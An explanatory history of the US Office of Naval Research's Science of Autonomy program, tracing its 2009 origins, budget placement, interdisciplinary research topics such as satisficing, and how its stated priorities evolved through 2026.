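# The Office of Naval Research's Science of Autonomy Program: Origins and Evolution

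## When did ONR create the program, and where did it put it?

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science and technology for the US Navy and Marine Corps, started its Science of Autonomy program in 2009. Marc Steinberg, who came to ONR after twenty years in the Navy's laboratories, has run it from the start. Autonomy here means a system's ability to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings without step-by-step human direction. The systems are mostly unmanned aircraft, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles. ONR uses the program to fund general methods that could serve many kinds of vehicle, and leaves new platforms and sensors to other programs.

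The program's creation date and its place within ONR are not obvious from the public record, but both are easier to understand with some knowledge of how ONR divides its work and money.

### Codes, budget categories and proposals

Congress founded ONR in 1946 to plan and encourage research for "future naval power", a phrase that the Office of Naval Research (2026) still quotes in its science and technology strategy. Such research accounts for about 1 percent of the Department of the Navy's budget, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Naval S&T Strategy* (2015). ONR manages nearly the full range of it, from basic research to advanced technology development. Solhan (2010), in *Ground Robotics Capability Conference and Exhibit*, put the Navy's science and technology funding for fiscal 2010 at $1,824 million, with roughly 40 percent for basic and early applied research.

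ONR identifies its departments by number. Around 2010 it had six, Codes 30 to 35, each with its own field. Code 32 covered ocean sensing, for instance, and Code 35 covered air warfare and weapons. A third digit marks a division within a department, so Code 351 is a division of Code 35. Program officers work below the division level. They choose a program's topics, answer questions from potential applicants and oversee the grants. A university that applied for a grant in 2011 had to enter the three-digit code and the program officer's name on the federal form, and ONR warned that it might reject applications without the code.

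The Pentagon numbers the stages of research. Basic research, or 6.1, is fundamental work without a specific product in view, and applied research, or 6.2, is work directed at a recognised military need. USC's *Guide to FY2019 Research Funding at the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2018) uses the same labels to help its professors find suitable funding. The Office of Naval Research's web page for the program, *Science of Autonomy*, asks for both basic research and "early applied research", by which ONR means testing whether results that have worked on paper or in simple laboratory experiments hold up at the scale of naval operations.

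The category affects a university's freedom to publish. The Office of Naval Research's *Long Range Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Navy and Marine Corps Science* (2011) places no restriction on publishing unclassified 6.1 research, wherever it is done. The same freedom covers 6.2 research done on a university campus, with rare exceptions, but not 6.2 research that a company does on its own premises.

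The long-range announcement is also a standing call for proposals across all of ONR's departments. In 2011 it stayed open for about a year, or until ONR replaced it, and researchers could apply at any time. ONR urged them to contact the relevant official before writing anything. The usual next step was a white paper, a short document that described the technical idea, its risks and, for basic research, its possible future use to the Navy. Applied proposals also had to explain how sailors or Marines would use the result and how one might test it. ONR did not require white papers but wrote that program officers "frequently desired" them. Researchers then submitted a full proposal with a technical volume and a cost volume. ONR normally awarded grants to universities and contracts to companies, and it set no standard award size. From time to time it also issued special notices, which were shorter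 calls on named topics that used the same application package.

The application route has changed little since then. Applicants now submit white papers for Science of Autonomy through a federal website called FedConnect, and full grant proposals through Grants.gov.

*Planning & Priority Setting for Basic Research* (Ng, 2010), by ONR's deputy director of research, describes how ONR adjusts funding for existing programs. Each year from September to December, departments brief their colleagues on programs that need more or less funding, and designated officials vote. They can move money within a department or between departments, but Ng marked a request for new money as "unlikely" to succeed. ONR also planned to have a panel of outside experts review every basic research program in its second or third year, which would mean around 2011 for a program begun in 2009.

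### Dating the program

The 2009 date comes from a biography of Steinberg in Penn State's *Science of Autonomy*, a notice for a seminar he gave there. It describes him as the program's officer "from the creation of that program in 2009", places him in Code 351, and adds that he now also helps manage ONR's separate Science of Artificial Intelligence program. The biography is weaker evidence than a founding document because it rests on the word of Steinberg, who has the closest connection to the program. But he is also the person most likely to know, and the Navy's budget papers fit his date.

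Each year the Navy sends Congress a book that justifies its research spending line by line. The May 2009 edition, the U.S. Navy's *Defense Research Sciences* (2009), has no heading for Science of Autonomy under the activity for air, ground and sea vehicles. The next edition, the U.S. Navy's *Defense Research Sciences* (2010), from February 2010, adds one for fiscal 2011 to identify "on-going efforts" that earlier books had not mentioned specifically. All five lines of work under it begin with the word "Continue". So the research was under way by early 2010 at the latest, before the Navy began to report it separately in fiscal 2011. Given this wording, some of the projects may be older than the program, and ONR may have gathered them under a new name in 2009.

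Anyone who relies only on ONR's calls for proposals will probably give the program a later start date. The Office of Naval Research's *Long Range Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Navy and Marine Corp Science* (2008), issued that September, lists no research topics and refers readers to ONR's website to find the right official. By September 2011, ONR was printing a description of each department's interests, including Science of Autonomy. Because the 2008 announcement also omits nearly everything else ONR was funding, it is not evidence of whether the program existed by then.

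An announcement in between, dated 24 September 2010, may also have used the name. The public notice of its fourth amendment, the Office of Naval Research's *Long Range Broad Agency Announcement for Navy and Marine Corps Science* (2011), doesn't show whether it did, because the notice covers changes to the proposal instructions and a new passage on special notices, but no topics. The February 2010 budget book predates both and is the earliest firm official mention.

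In March 2010, Solhan showed a robotics conference a list of ONR's contacts for unmanned systems. It listed Steinberg for "Intelligent Autonomy" and mission-control interfaces for unmanned aircraft, but did not include Science of Autonomy. The Navy had put that name in its budget book a month earlier, so the omission probably reflects the slide's audience, people interested in ground robots, rather than the state of the program.

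### An aviation address for a general program

ONR's 2011 announcement put Science of Autonomy in Code 35, by then called Naval Air Warfare and Weapons. It was the thirteenth of fifteen topics under aerospace science research, listed after the detection of weapons of mass destruction at sea and before turbine engines. The department worked on aircraft, propulsion, explosives, lasers and similar subjects.

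This is an odd place for a program whose scope, in the same text, included air, sea, undersea and ground systems. Three entries higher, ONR described "intelligent autonomy", which fit an aviation department because it concerned the control of unmanned naval aircraft and their operation from ships. Science of Autonomy was probably put there because Steinberg already ran the department's autonomy work, and ONR programs are housed in their program officer's department. No ONR document gives this as the reason. As of April 2026, ONR still listed the program under Code 351, with Steinberg as its contact.

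Other departments had autonomy work of their own. The table sets the contact list of March 2010 beside the announcement of September 2011.

| Code | Department | Unmanned-systems work, March 2010 | Autonomy topics, September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Expeditionary Maneuver Warfare and Combating Terrorism | Vision-based perception and autonomy algorithms for ground vehicles | Affordable autonomy for unmanned systems, within research on maneuver |
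| 31 | Command, control, communications, intelligence and surveillance | Image understanding, robotic perception, planning in uncertain environments | Intelligent and autonomous systems |
| 32 | Ocean Battlespace Sensing | Unmanned underwater systems | None under that name |
| 33 | Sea Warfare and Weapons | Autonomy for unmanned surface vessels | Autonomy for unmanned vehicles; autonomous shipboard machinery |
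| 34 | Warfighter Performance | Natural-language dialogue with autonomous systems, human tracking | Human-robot interaction, biorobotics |
| 35 | Air Warfare and Weapons | Autonomy and control interfaces for unmanned aircraft | Intelligent autonomy, Science of Autonomy, autonomy for collaborating systems |

Much of this division was by type of vehicle. Code 30 was responsible for ground robots, Code 32 for underwater vehicles, Code 33 for surface vessels and Code 35 for aircraft. A researcher with a method for dividing tasks among machines that keep losing contact with one another, for example, would have had to present it as a boat problem or an aircraft problem, even though the mathematics might be much the same for both. A group of machines that included both boats and aircraft would have had no natural sponsor. A program that covered all the domains could fund the method once and then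 test which domains it worked in. ONR wrote in 2011 that the different domains had "traditionally been somewhat separated", and it made new research teams across the disciplines a key goal.

Two of the departments already worked on problems that were not tied to a type of vehicle. Code 31 covered machine reasoning and planning, and Code 34 covered human-robot interaction. The new program could combine questions of reasoning, control and human partnership in one project that covered several kinds of vehicle. A contact list or a call for proposals cannot show how the program officers settled the overlaps among themselves.

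### What came before

By 2009, the Navy had been researching autonomy for about thirty years. The *Autonomous timeline* of the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), the Navy's in-house laboratory under ONR, includes a 1979 unmanned submersible that could run for 25 hours at 5 knots. It steered by a radio navigation system and a microcomputer with a preset program, which would hardly count as autonomy in the sense of adapting to surroundings. In 1981, NRL set up a Navy center for applied research in artificial intelligence. ONR's own investments included the REMUS underwater vehicles of the 1990s and early 2000s, which the chief of naval research still cited as a success in Duffie's (2026) *'We Think in Decades'*.

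The nearest predecessor in subject was an effort of the early 2000s, which ONR set out in a leaflet, the Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Operations*. It was a "Future Naval Capability", ONR's term for a package of work that it intends to hand over to the officials who buy equipment. Its five priorities ran in order:

1. vehicles that commanders could retask during a mission, to give access to contested areas
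2. small, low-energy sensors
3. automatic processing of surveillance data
4. communications that resist jamming
5. less human intervention in operating the vehicles

Autonomy in the strict sense came last. The projects were organized by vehicle type, with separate programs for aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, and another for aircraft propulsion. Nearly every project had a customer and a delivery year. Sensor modules for ground vehicles, for example, were due to go to the Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle program in fiscal 2004.

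The leaflet already contains some elements of the later program. Under the fifth priority, ONR promised "Intelligent Autonomy" for fiscal 2007, with fault-tolerant control and planning for groups of air, ground and underwater vehicles. It also named autonomous control theory and the automation of human decisions as basic research that would sustain the effort. Steinberg's aircraft work was called Intelligent Autonomy in 2010, and his laboratory research had included control systems that reconfigure themselves. The later program may reasonably be seen as a descendant of the earlier effort, though ONR does not say so in these documents. The change of purpose is clearer. In the early 2000s ONR treated general theory as support for particular vehicles with delivery dates, while in Science of Autonomy it made the theory itself the goal and dropped the vehicles.

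### Why 2009?

Steinberg's biography, the budget books and the announcements give no reason for creating the program, but the circumstances were favourable. The U.S. Navy's budget book of May 2009 recorded an increase in basic research from fiscal 2008 to fiscal 2009, at the direction of the Secretary of Defense. Funding for the vehicles activity, where Science of Autonomy would soon appear, rose from $44.1 million to an estimated $51.9 million. If new money was usually as hard to get as Ng suggested, this was a good year to start a program. Ng's slides of May 2010 also listed "Autonomous Sciences" first among eight areas of research emphasis, and one of their criteria for overseeing research was that its main lines should not centre on a platform. Science of Autonomy fits that criterion closely, but the slides came after the program began and may reflect an earlier ONR decision.

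Two well-known advisory studies can be ruled out as causes of ONR's program. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on autonomy in July 2012, three years too late to have prompted the program. Its task force named poor coordination of research and development between the military services as one of the main obstacles to wider use of unmanned systems. It recommended a crosscutting approach, which sounds like an argument for a program such as ONR's at the level of the whole Pentagon.

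The Navy's own advisers reported later still. The Naval Research Advisory Committee (2012) published its autonomy study that November. The request for the study came out of discussions with senior Navy staff in late 2011, after ONR had published its description of Science of Autonomy in the long-range announcement. The panel had about four months and met more than 80 experts, and it acknowledged that the Defense Science Board and the Naval Studies Board had recently studied the same subject. The studies show that interest in autonomy was spreading through the defence establishment by 2012, but ONR had a research program in place before they appeared.

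### What the program costs

The Navy's budget books group Science of Autonomy with other research on air, ground and sea vehicles and give a figure only for the whole activity. That figure was $51.0 million in fiscal 2009, an estimated $52.3 million in fiscal 2010 and a request of $56.5 million for fiscal 2011. The money also had to cover hull hydrodynamics, jet noise, batteries and rotorcraft research, so none of these sums is the program's own budget. The U.S. Navy's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) still describes the program in a paragraph without a separate figure, as part of an activity for which the Navy requested $56.5 million for fiscal 2020.

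The program could have drawn no more than that sum from this activity in that year. Its total funding could have been higher, because the sum includes only basic research, and the 6.2 money comes from elsewhere in the budget. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) put the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems of every kind at $13.4 billion. The Navy's entire basic research activity on vehicles, in which Science of Autonomy is one of several headings, would come to less than half of one percent of that.

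## Why did the program join control theory, AI, cognitive science and biology?

ONR wanted mixed groups of unmanned vehicles to carry out complicated missions with far less human control, and no single discipline covers all the problems this raises. If an aircraft, a boat and a submersible search an area together, someone has to work out how to steer each one, how to divide the area, what the supervising sailor needs to know and what happens when the radio link fails. Different research communities had worked on each of these problems. ONR's early descriptions of the program did not explain this reasoning at length, but the program's goals and topics make it fairly clear.

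### The 2011 definition

The goal of Science of Autonomy, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* (2011), is for "heterogeneous" unmanned systems to perform complex naval missions robustly and "with greatly reduced need for human intervention". Heterogeneous systems are groups of vehicles that differ in movement, sensing, communications or degree of autonomy. ONR added that the methods should promote "effective collaboration with humans". Collaboration requires some understanding of how people think, whereas an engineer could reduce human intervention just by leaving people out.

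ONR named control theory, computational intelligence (a family of AI methods that includes neural networks) and human factors engineering, which fits machines and tasks to people. It also listed biology and animal behaviour, cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience as "related fields". The program excluded new hardware, so teams did not have to build a vehicle. This probably made it easier for psychologists and biologists to join the mixed teams ONR wanted.

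The same announcement has an entry for "Intelligent autonomy" with an identically worded exclusion, but the two entries differ in most other respects.

| | Intelligent autonomy | Science of Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What ONR sought | Technologies for safe, reliable and scalable control | New methods and principles |
| Vehicles | Unmanned naval aircraft | Air, sea, undersea and ground systems |
| Problems | Shipboard operations, supervision of mixed teams, several users sharing the same vehicles | Complex missions across many types of vehicle, collaboration with people |
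| Disciplines named | None | Control theory, computational intelligence, human factors, biology, psychology, neuroscience |

In Intelligent Autonomy, ONR started from a naval problem and was open to any discipline that could solve it. In Science of Autonomy, it started from the disciplines and asked for results that would apply to many naval problems. For example, a procedure for bringing several unmanned aircraft back to one ship would suit Intelligent Autonomy, while a proof that a class of such procedures works for any vehicles with unreliable communications would suit Science of Autonomy.

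### What each field could contribute

Control theorists study feedback, in which a system repeatedly measures its error and corrects it. They can often prove that the error will shrink, a property they call stability. Suppose a vehicle corrects its heading once a second by 1.5 times the error it measures. An error of 10 degrees becomes −5, then 2.5, then −1.25, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If each measurement arrives one second late, the same rule produces −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25 degrees, and the swings keep growing. For the error to shrink, the correction factor must be below 2 with fresh measurements, but below 1 with the delay. Guarantees of this kind matter for vehicles that depend on slow or broken communications.

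Feedback keeps a vehicle on a chosen course, but choosing the course requires other methods, such as the planning and learning that AI researchers study. Anthony Seman makes a similar distinction for ship machinery in the Office of Naval Research's magazine, *Future Force* (2014). The machinery has too many possible configurations for designers to evaluate them all in advance. He proposes "intelligent control", which uses reasoning to find a solution for the current situation. Such methods seldom come with a guarantee like the one in the heading example, which is a good reason for AI researchers and control theorists to work together.

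Cognitive scientists and human factors engineers can supply a model of the human partner. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomous systems at the Navy's aircraft research center, told the same magazine that no mission manager could sort through all the data from fast-moving aircraft. A vehicle needs to send enough data for its supervisor to judge what it is doing, but sending everything will overload the supervisor. The right amount depends on human attention and memory, which control engineers normally have no reason to study.

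Biologists study animals that already do something similar with very little computing power. Insect colonies coordinate without a leader that tracks every member. Birds, bees and fish navigate by the polarization of skylight, the direction in which the light waves vibrate. The pattern depends on the sun's position, so even a small patch of sky is enough to find north. In 1997 the University of Zurich built robots that navigated as ants do, mainly to understand the ants. Another ONR department, Code 30, later paid a company to adapt the idea for ground vehicles. A new polarized-light sensor would fall outside Science of Autonomy, but a general rule for weighing skylight against other cues could qualify.

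### The five topics of 2013

ONR applied this approach to five topics in special notice 13-SN-0005 and planned to start basic research on all of them in fiscal 2013. It published a synopsis, *Special Program Announcement for 2013* (2012), on 6 December 2012, with Steinberg as a contact.

ONR did not drop the call, although the synopsis is labeled "cancellation". In a companion notice of the same date, ONR explained that it had posted the call on a federal contracting website by mistake, since it was offering only grants. ONR's *Special Notices* page lists the call as published on 9 January 2013, with white papers due 23 days later, on 1 February, and full proposals due on 18 March. Because it offered only grants, the call was in practice aimed at universities.

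The synopsis lists five topics by title only, so the problems behind them have to be inferred from the wording and from related research. The first, satisficing, means choosing the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. It has the clearest body of published work, which is discussed below. The other four topics follow.

**Shared representations of perceptual data.** A vehicle may store its surroundings as a million distance readings, while its supervisor thinks of "a small boat behind the pier". ONR wanted "cognitively compatible" representations, in words and images, to help people and machines work together. The topic joins machine perception with cognitive psychology and human factors. A summary that suits a person may omit measurements a controller needs, and only experiments with people can show whether the summary helps them.

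ONR proposed **mental simulation** as a "unifying framework" for perception, cognition and control, including in dexterous robots. In the heading example, if the vehicle can predict its present heading from the last measurement and the commands it has sent since, it can correct the predicted error and avoid most of the harm from the delay. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* extends this idea from movement control to mental imagery and perception. On this theory, the brain runs an internal model of the body alongside the body itself, and can also run the model alone to imagine an action. A robot could use such a model to try out actions before performing them. Wilson, Krause and colleagues (2016) gave a robot a rudimentary form of this ability. It generated variations of a situation and used the simulated results to generalize from a single example. Their work has no known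 connection with ONR's call.

The topic "Structured Machine Learning for Scene Understanding" joins machine learning and computer vision, and could also draw on research into how people perceive scenes. Structured learning usually means predicting several related labels together. For example, a blurred shape on the water is hard to identify on its own, but a wake behind it makes it more likely to be a boat.

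**"Integrated Autonomy for Long Duration Operations".** A vehicle that spends months at sea must cope with worn parts, falling energy reserves and outdated information. If its planner does not account for a failing motor, it may choose a route the vehicle can't complete. Planning, learning, fault detection and control therefore have to work as one system. In 2026, ONR's web page for the program still described missions that far outlast the information available at the start.

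### Satisficing

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) recounts that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, formed the word "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice" and illustrated the idea with a mathematical model of foraging. Simon wanted a theory of choice that fit the information and computing capacity "actually possessed by organisms, including man". ONR's topic covered people, animals and engineered systems, which was close to Simon's original scope.

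An invented example shows why a naval vehicle might satisfice. The vehicle inspects possible sites for a sensor one at a time and accepts the first whose quality is above a threshold *t*. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each site passes with probability 1 − *t*, and the search takes 1/(1 − *t*) inspections on average. The accepted site's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between *t* and 1, so it averages (1 + *t*)/2. With *t* = 0.8, the vehicle makes 5 inspections on average and accepts a site with an average quality of 0.90.

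Suppose a second vehicle inspects ten sites and returns to the best. The site it chooses has an average quality of 10/11, or about 0.91, so it makes twice as many inspections as the first vehicle for a gain of 0.01. The first vehicle could match that average by raising its threshold to 9/11, about 0.82, and would then need only 5.5 inspections on average.

About 11 percent of the time, none of the first ten sites reaches 0.8. The first vehicle then keeps searching until it finds one that does, while the second, which always stops at ten, is left with a site below 0.8. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the mission can better tolerate a late result or a poor one.

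The example also assumes unlimited independent sites, perfect measurements, equal effort for each inspection and no effort to go back. Most importantly, it assumes that the designer knows the range of quality in advance. If no site in the area exceeded 0.7, the first vehicle would search forever, while the second would still find something usable.

Reverdy and colleagues drop the assumption of perfect measurement. In their problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. The usual aim is to find the machine with the highest average payout, which takes many trials when two machines are nearly equal. If the gap between them is ten times smaller, the minimum number of trials of the worse one is about a hundred times larger. Reverdy and colleagues instead set a threshold, *M*, and count a choice as a loss only if its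 average reward, *m*, is below *M*. The loss is then *M* − *m*. They also let the decision-maker accept a chosen level of confidence that an option is good enough. In some versions of the problem, the decision-maker must keep exploring indefinitely, and in others it can stop after a finite number of trials.

### A study of people and robots

In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how people satisfice and then programmed robots to do the same. The study's 2023 preprint credits ONR grant N00014-13-1-0561. The "13" indicates fiscal 2013, when ONR planned to start work on the five topics, and the study's subject closely matches the first of them. But the preprint does not name Science of Autonomy, so the connection with the program is likely but unconfirmed.

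In the first experiment, participants saw two objects on a screen and had to pick the "treasure". They could use four clues: color, shape, contour and the orientation of lines. After 240 practice trials, one group had 750 milliseconds for each decision and another had 500. The model that best fit participants' choices used all four clues without time pressure, three at 750 milliseconds and two at 500.

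Chen and colleagues wrote three rules that drop clues in a similar way. The one that best matched people takes the most informative clues first and adds up the evidence. It then multiplies the total by a discount factor, exp(−λ/*T*), for every clue used, where *T* is the time allowed and λ is a constant. A shorter deadline therefore favors fewer clues. They tested the rules on a standard dataset of 1,728 cars, each with six features. Under moderate time pressure, all three rules classified the cars more accurately than a method that used every feature.

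Chen and colleagues call that method "Bayes optimal", but it is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent. If some features repeat the same information, it counts that evidence twice, and leaving features out can correct this. The result supports using fewer features with this classifier, but does not show that a simple rule can beat the best possible inference.

In the second experiment, six participants completed 54 trials in a virtual-reality room, searching for objects and deciding which were treasures. In one condition they had to pay to see each object's features, and could afford only one feature per object on average. Two planning algorithms, which calculated a route and a spending plan, outperformed the participants in all six case studies on all four measures, including distance traveled and correct classifications. Human shortcuts offered little advantage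 because a budget is easy to express mathematically.

In fog, people did better than the planners, which needed visible targets to plan around and often had none. The best human participants followed walls until a target appeared, then went straight to it. If that revealed no target, they swept a room or wandered at random. Chen and colleagues turned this behavior into an algorithm, AdaptiveSwitch, that switches exploration strategies when the current one has gone too long without finding a target. In two simulated foggy workspaces, with 7, 13 or 15 targets, it found every target in all six cases. Random wandering alone found every target in one case, and room-sweeping alone in none.

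They also tested AdaptiveSwitch on a small wheeled robot in a box, about 3 by 2 meters, filled with real fog. They compared it with a simpler rule, under which the robot mostly drives forward and turns at obstacles, running each rule five times in each of three layouts. The robot found all the targets with both rules, but traveled between 23 and 37 percent less distance with AdaptiveSwitch. The physical test did not include the planners. In simulation, their main weakness was that they could not explore without a target in sight, so a planner with a built-in exploration routine would be a stronger comparison.

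The two conditions suggest where engineers should copy people. Some human shortcuts may exist because the brain has limited time and memory, and a computer with different limits may not need them. But in fog, people and robots both lack information, so human methods may be more worth copying there.

Psychologists also disagree about why people use shortcuts. In experiments described in *A simple satisficing model*, people under time pressure tended to take the first option that met their standard. According to *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, simple rules can save effort with little loss of accuracy. But the paper also describes neural-network models that weigh many clues at once, without a long series of steps. If the brain works like those models, saving effort may not be the reason people ignore clues. An engineer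 can test whether a rule works on a robot without settling this dispute, but needs a psychologist to find out whether the rule describes how people decide.

### Joint work or separate projects?

In the synopsis of its call, ONR described the challenges as multidisciplinary but did not require each proposal to come from a mixed team. Some topics depended on collaboration more than others. Studying satisficing in people, animals and machines would be hard within one department, whereas a computer vision group could work on scene understanding alone.

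Chen and colleagues, who came from mechanical engineering, biomedical engineering, cognitive neuroscience and other departments, did produce joint work. Their fog algorithm depended directly on the human experiment, though ideas moved mostly from people to robots. Reverdy and colleagues also had ONR funding, along with Army money, but all three worked in engineering departments. They took a concept from the social sciences and developed it mathematically, without a new experiment on people or animals. Neither paper names an ONR program, so the two papers illustrate both outcomes but can't show how common each was under Science of Autonomy.

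A later ONR-sponsored project planned more ambitious collaboration. Boston University's *BU-led Research Team Wins Competitive $7.5 million MURI Grant* announced work on robots inspired by the way animals and people navigate. MURI is a Pentagon grant competition for multidisciplinary university teams. Boston University's *Neuro-Autonomy* describes a team that includes specialists in robotics and neuroscience and divides its work into four "tightly coupled" parts. The researchers planned to record animals and people finding their way, build algorithms from the results and run matching tests on robots. Boston University expected the robot tests to prompt new biological experiments, so that each field would learn from the other. The announcement used the heading "Advancing a Science of Autonomy", but that does not establish that Steinberg's program paid for the project.

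The separation that ONR had complained of in 2011 still existed across the Navy a year later. In November 2012, the Naval Research Advisory Committee found that the communities working on autonomous systems were "very diverse and distributed". In a briefing on its study, the committee urged the Navy to "break down silos" and build a single autonomy community. This criticism supports ONR's view of the problem, but it doesn't test whether the program's approach worked, because it covered procurement as well as research and came before ONR had made any awards under the 2013 call.

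## How did its stated priorities change between 2011 and 2026?

ONR kept the program's main research areas for at least a decade. The two largest additions were research on verifying that autonomous systems are safe and applied work that tests new methods under naval conditions. ONR also began describing the program in much longer texts, which makes some old interests look new.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) described the program in about a hundred words in its long-range announcement for fiscal 2017, dated 28 September 2016, and repeated the text for fiscal 2018. In September 2019 Jason Stack, ONR's portfolio manager for autonomy, briefed a National Academy of Sciences committee on the Coast Guard. *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Stack, 2019) includes one slide on the program and a backup slide comparing it with ONR's AI research. The latest description is ONR's web page for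 the program, as it stood in April 2026.

| Date | What ONR wanted | Disciplines named |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Complex missions by mixed groups of vehicles, with less human intervention and effective collaboration with people | Control theory, computational intelligence, human factors, and related fields such as biology, psychology and neuroscience |
| Fiscal 2017 and 2018 | Self-organizing groups of vehicles; learning and reasoning; human interaction; perception | Control theory, computational intelligence, human factors, biology, economics, management theory, psychology, neuroscience |
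| September 2019 | Scalable robust collaboration; intelligence enablers and architectures; human collaboration; perception and intelligent decision-making | AI, control theory, systems biology, information theory, game theory, economics, oceanography and other environmental sciences |
| April 2026 | The same four areas in more detail; verification and safe autonomy; a separate part for early applied research | AI and machine learning; control theory, applied mathematics and operations research; human factors, psychology and cognitive science; neuroscience and biology; economics; physics and oceanography |

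ONR's entries for fiscal 2017 and 2018 were short and referred readers to its website for more detail, so an item missing from them may already have been part of the program.

### The four continuing areas

The four areas of 2019 closely match those of fiscal 2017. The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Enterprise Addendum to the Naval Research and Development Framework*, apparently from 2017, also includes close versions of the 2019 names in a list of autonomy work for naval aviation.

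"Scalable robust collaboration" is about groups of vehicles that organize themselves. Stack thought simple vehicles that communicate very little could together form a versatile group, and he wanted mathematical tools to design such groups and predict their behavior. ONR now also requires the methods to work under realistic assumptions about what the vehicles can perceive and communicate. It is also interested in groups that learn and perceive jointly, which is harder than coordinating their movements.

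The vaguest of the four names, "Intelligence enablers and architectures," covers learning and reasoning, and the software that connects them to perception and control. Stack included missions so long that their starting assumptions stop being true. On the current page, ONR explains that problems can arise that the designers' failure analysis missed, the goals can change, or progress can become hard to judge. For example, a vehicle that has searched for a drifting object for a month may not be able to tell whether it has been unlucky or is searching in the wrong place. Long operations were already one of the five topics of the 2013 call, so the current page describes an existing interest more fully.

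The same is true of much of the text on perception. In fiscal 2017 ONR asked for "organic" perception, which uses the vehicle's own sensors, to support the vehicle's decisions. It now wants vehicles to judge when to explore a wide area and when to act on what they know, and to make quick "satisficing" decisions, which were also a topic of the 2013 call.

ONR's priorities for human collaboration changed more. In fiscal 2017 it wanted machines to understand the intentions of teammates, adversaries and bystanders. By 2019 Stack had divided the area into roles, communication and comprehension, and put intent recognition under a separate heading for applied work on vehicles. ONR now asks for two-way communication and comprehension, and for automation that can "explain its capabilities to the user".

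Stack's briefing suggests why. He wanted sailors to rely on a machine to the right degree, without misusing it or leaving it unused. Someone who overestimates a vehicle may send it on a mission it can't complete, and someone who underestimates it may never launch it. A vehicle that can describe its own limits could help prevent both errors without having to explain every decision.

### New disciplines and new names

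The list of disciplines grew partly because ONR changed its vocabulary. Computational intelligence, which ONR named in 2011, already included neural networks, and learning was one of the program's areas by fiscal 2017. Listing "machine learning" made the topic easier to recognize but probably admitted little research that ONR would have rejected before. Economics was on the list by fiscal 2017, along with management theory, which ONR has since dropped. Stack paired economics with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory could help vehicles divide tasks among themselves.

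Oceanography is a more substantial addition. Stack described autonomy as working closely with the sciences of the naval environment, and ONR now asks for methods that predict and exploit features of the ocean. Suppose a submersible moves at 2 knots through the water and has to cover 12 nautical miles. The trip takes 12 hours against a 1-knot current and 4 hours with it. A vehicle that can predict when the current will turn may do better to wait, so ocean forecasting becomes part of planning the trip.

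ONR also set two conditions for the research. Methods must be mathematically rigorous or grounded in general scientific principles. This standard was in the program's description by March 2023, when Penn State printed it for Steinberg's seminar. The research must also matter to the Navy, although it should not serve only one type of vehicle. ONR's examples of naval problems include long deployments, poor communications and users with little experience. These resemble the "naval unique needs" that Stack listed in 2019 to explain why the Navy could not simply wait for industry. He argued that companies usually have large sets of labeled pictures, video or text, while the Navy has large amounts of sonar and other data that contain few examples of what it is looking for.

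### Verification and safe autonomy

On its current page, ONR lists verification and safe autonomy as a fifth research challenge. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. In a single line, ONR asks for methods suited to advanced autonomy and uncertain naval environments.

This needs research as well as more testing. Suppose engineers want to be 95 percent confident that a vehicle fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If they rely only on tests, they need 2,995 missions without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. The calculation assumes that the missions are independent and typical of real use. If the vehicle keeps learning afterwards, or meets conditions that the tests left out, the engineers can no longer rely on the result. A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of situations at once, but only while its assumptions hold.

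In fiscal 2017, ONR was already asking, in the neighboring entry for Intelligent Autonomy, for ways to verify methods that are hard to test, such as decentralized control and algorithms that can behave differently on identical inputs. In 2019 Stack placed verification under "cross-application" enablers, an applied category. He listed almost the same four areas for that category as for Science of Autonomy, but mentioned verification only in the applied list. Although his slides were brief, the omission from the basic research program therefore seems to reflect a real division of work.

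Verification probably became one of the program's own challenges after September 2019. It was one by April 2026, and the program page's submission instructions suggest that it was one before June 2025. The page tells applicants to send white papers through FedConnect, under an announcement that ONR issued in October 2024. But ONR stopped accepting submissions there with an amendment of 29 May 2025, according to SamSearch's *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), and now uses its own portal. ONR's page for another program, on naval cybernetics, had the new instructions by September 2025. ONR seems not to have revised the Science of Autonomy page since the change, so the current instructions are in the amended announcement.

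### From the laboratory to naval scale

Much of the page's material on early applied research comes from the Intelligent Autonomy entry, though it looks new compared with the program's earlier descriptions.

| Intelligent Autonomy, fiscal 2017 | Early applied research in Science of Autonomy, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distributed control of many unmanned systems in complex airspaces | Decentralized control of many autonomous systems in complex naval environments |
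| Safe, perception-based control in cluttered environments | Perception-based decisions and control in cluttered naval environments |
| Verification and validation of advanced autonomy | Systematic methods for design, analysis, verification, validation and testing |
| Teaming with crewed systems and units | Integration with crewed systems, including new divisions of roles |
| Safe operations at sea | Safe operations that address the special problems of the sea |

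All five topics of the older entry reappear, and ONR has widened them from aircraft to autonomous systems in general. No ONR document announces a merger, but Steinberg was already responsible for both subjects around 2010, so combining them would have been simple. Combining them still changed the program, which now starts from naval problems as well as scientific disciplines.

Of the requests ONR added after the older entry, the most important is to test laboratory results at naval scale, with realistic distances, speeds, users and missions. A mathematically correct method that worked well in the laboratory could still be useless at sea. For example, suppose each vehicle in a group has to exchange one message with every other vehicle. Five vehicles form 10 pairs, but 100 vehicles form 4,950. On a shared channel that carries one exchange every tenth of a second, the small group finishes in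 1 second and the large one in 8 minutes and 15 seconds.

ONR also wants studies that compare the strengths and weaknesses of new methods on naval problems. Such studies could be especially useful because researchers who invent a method may have little reason to test it against the best alternatives.

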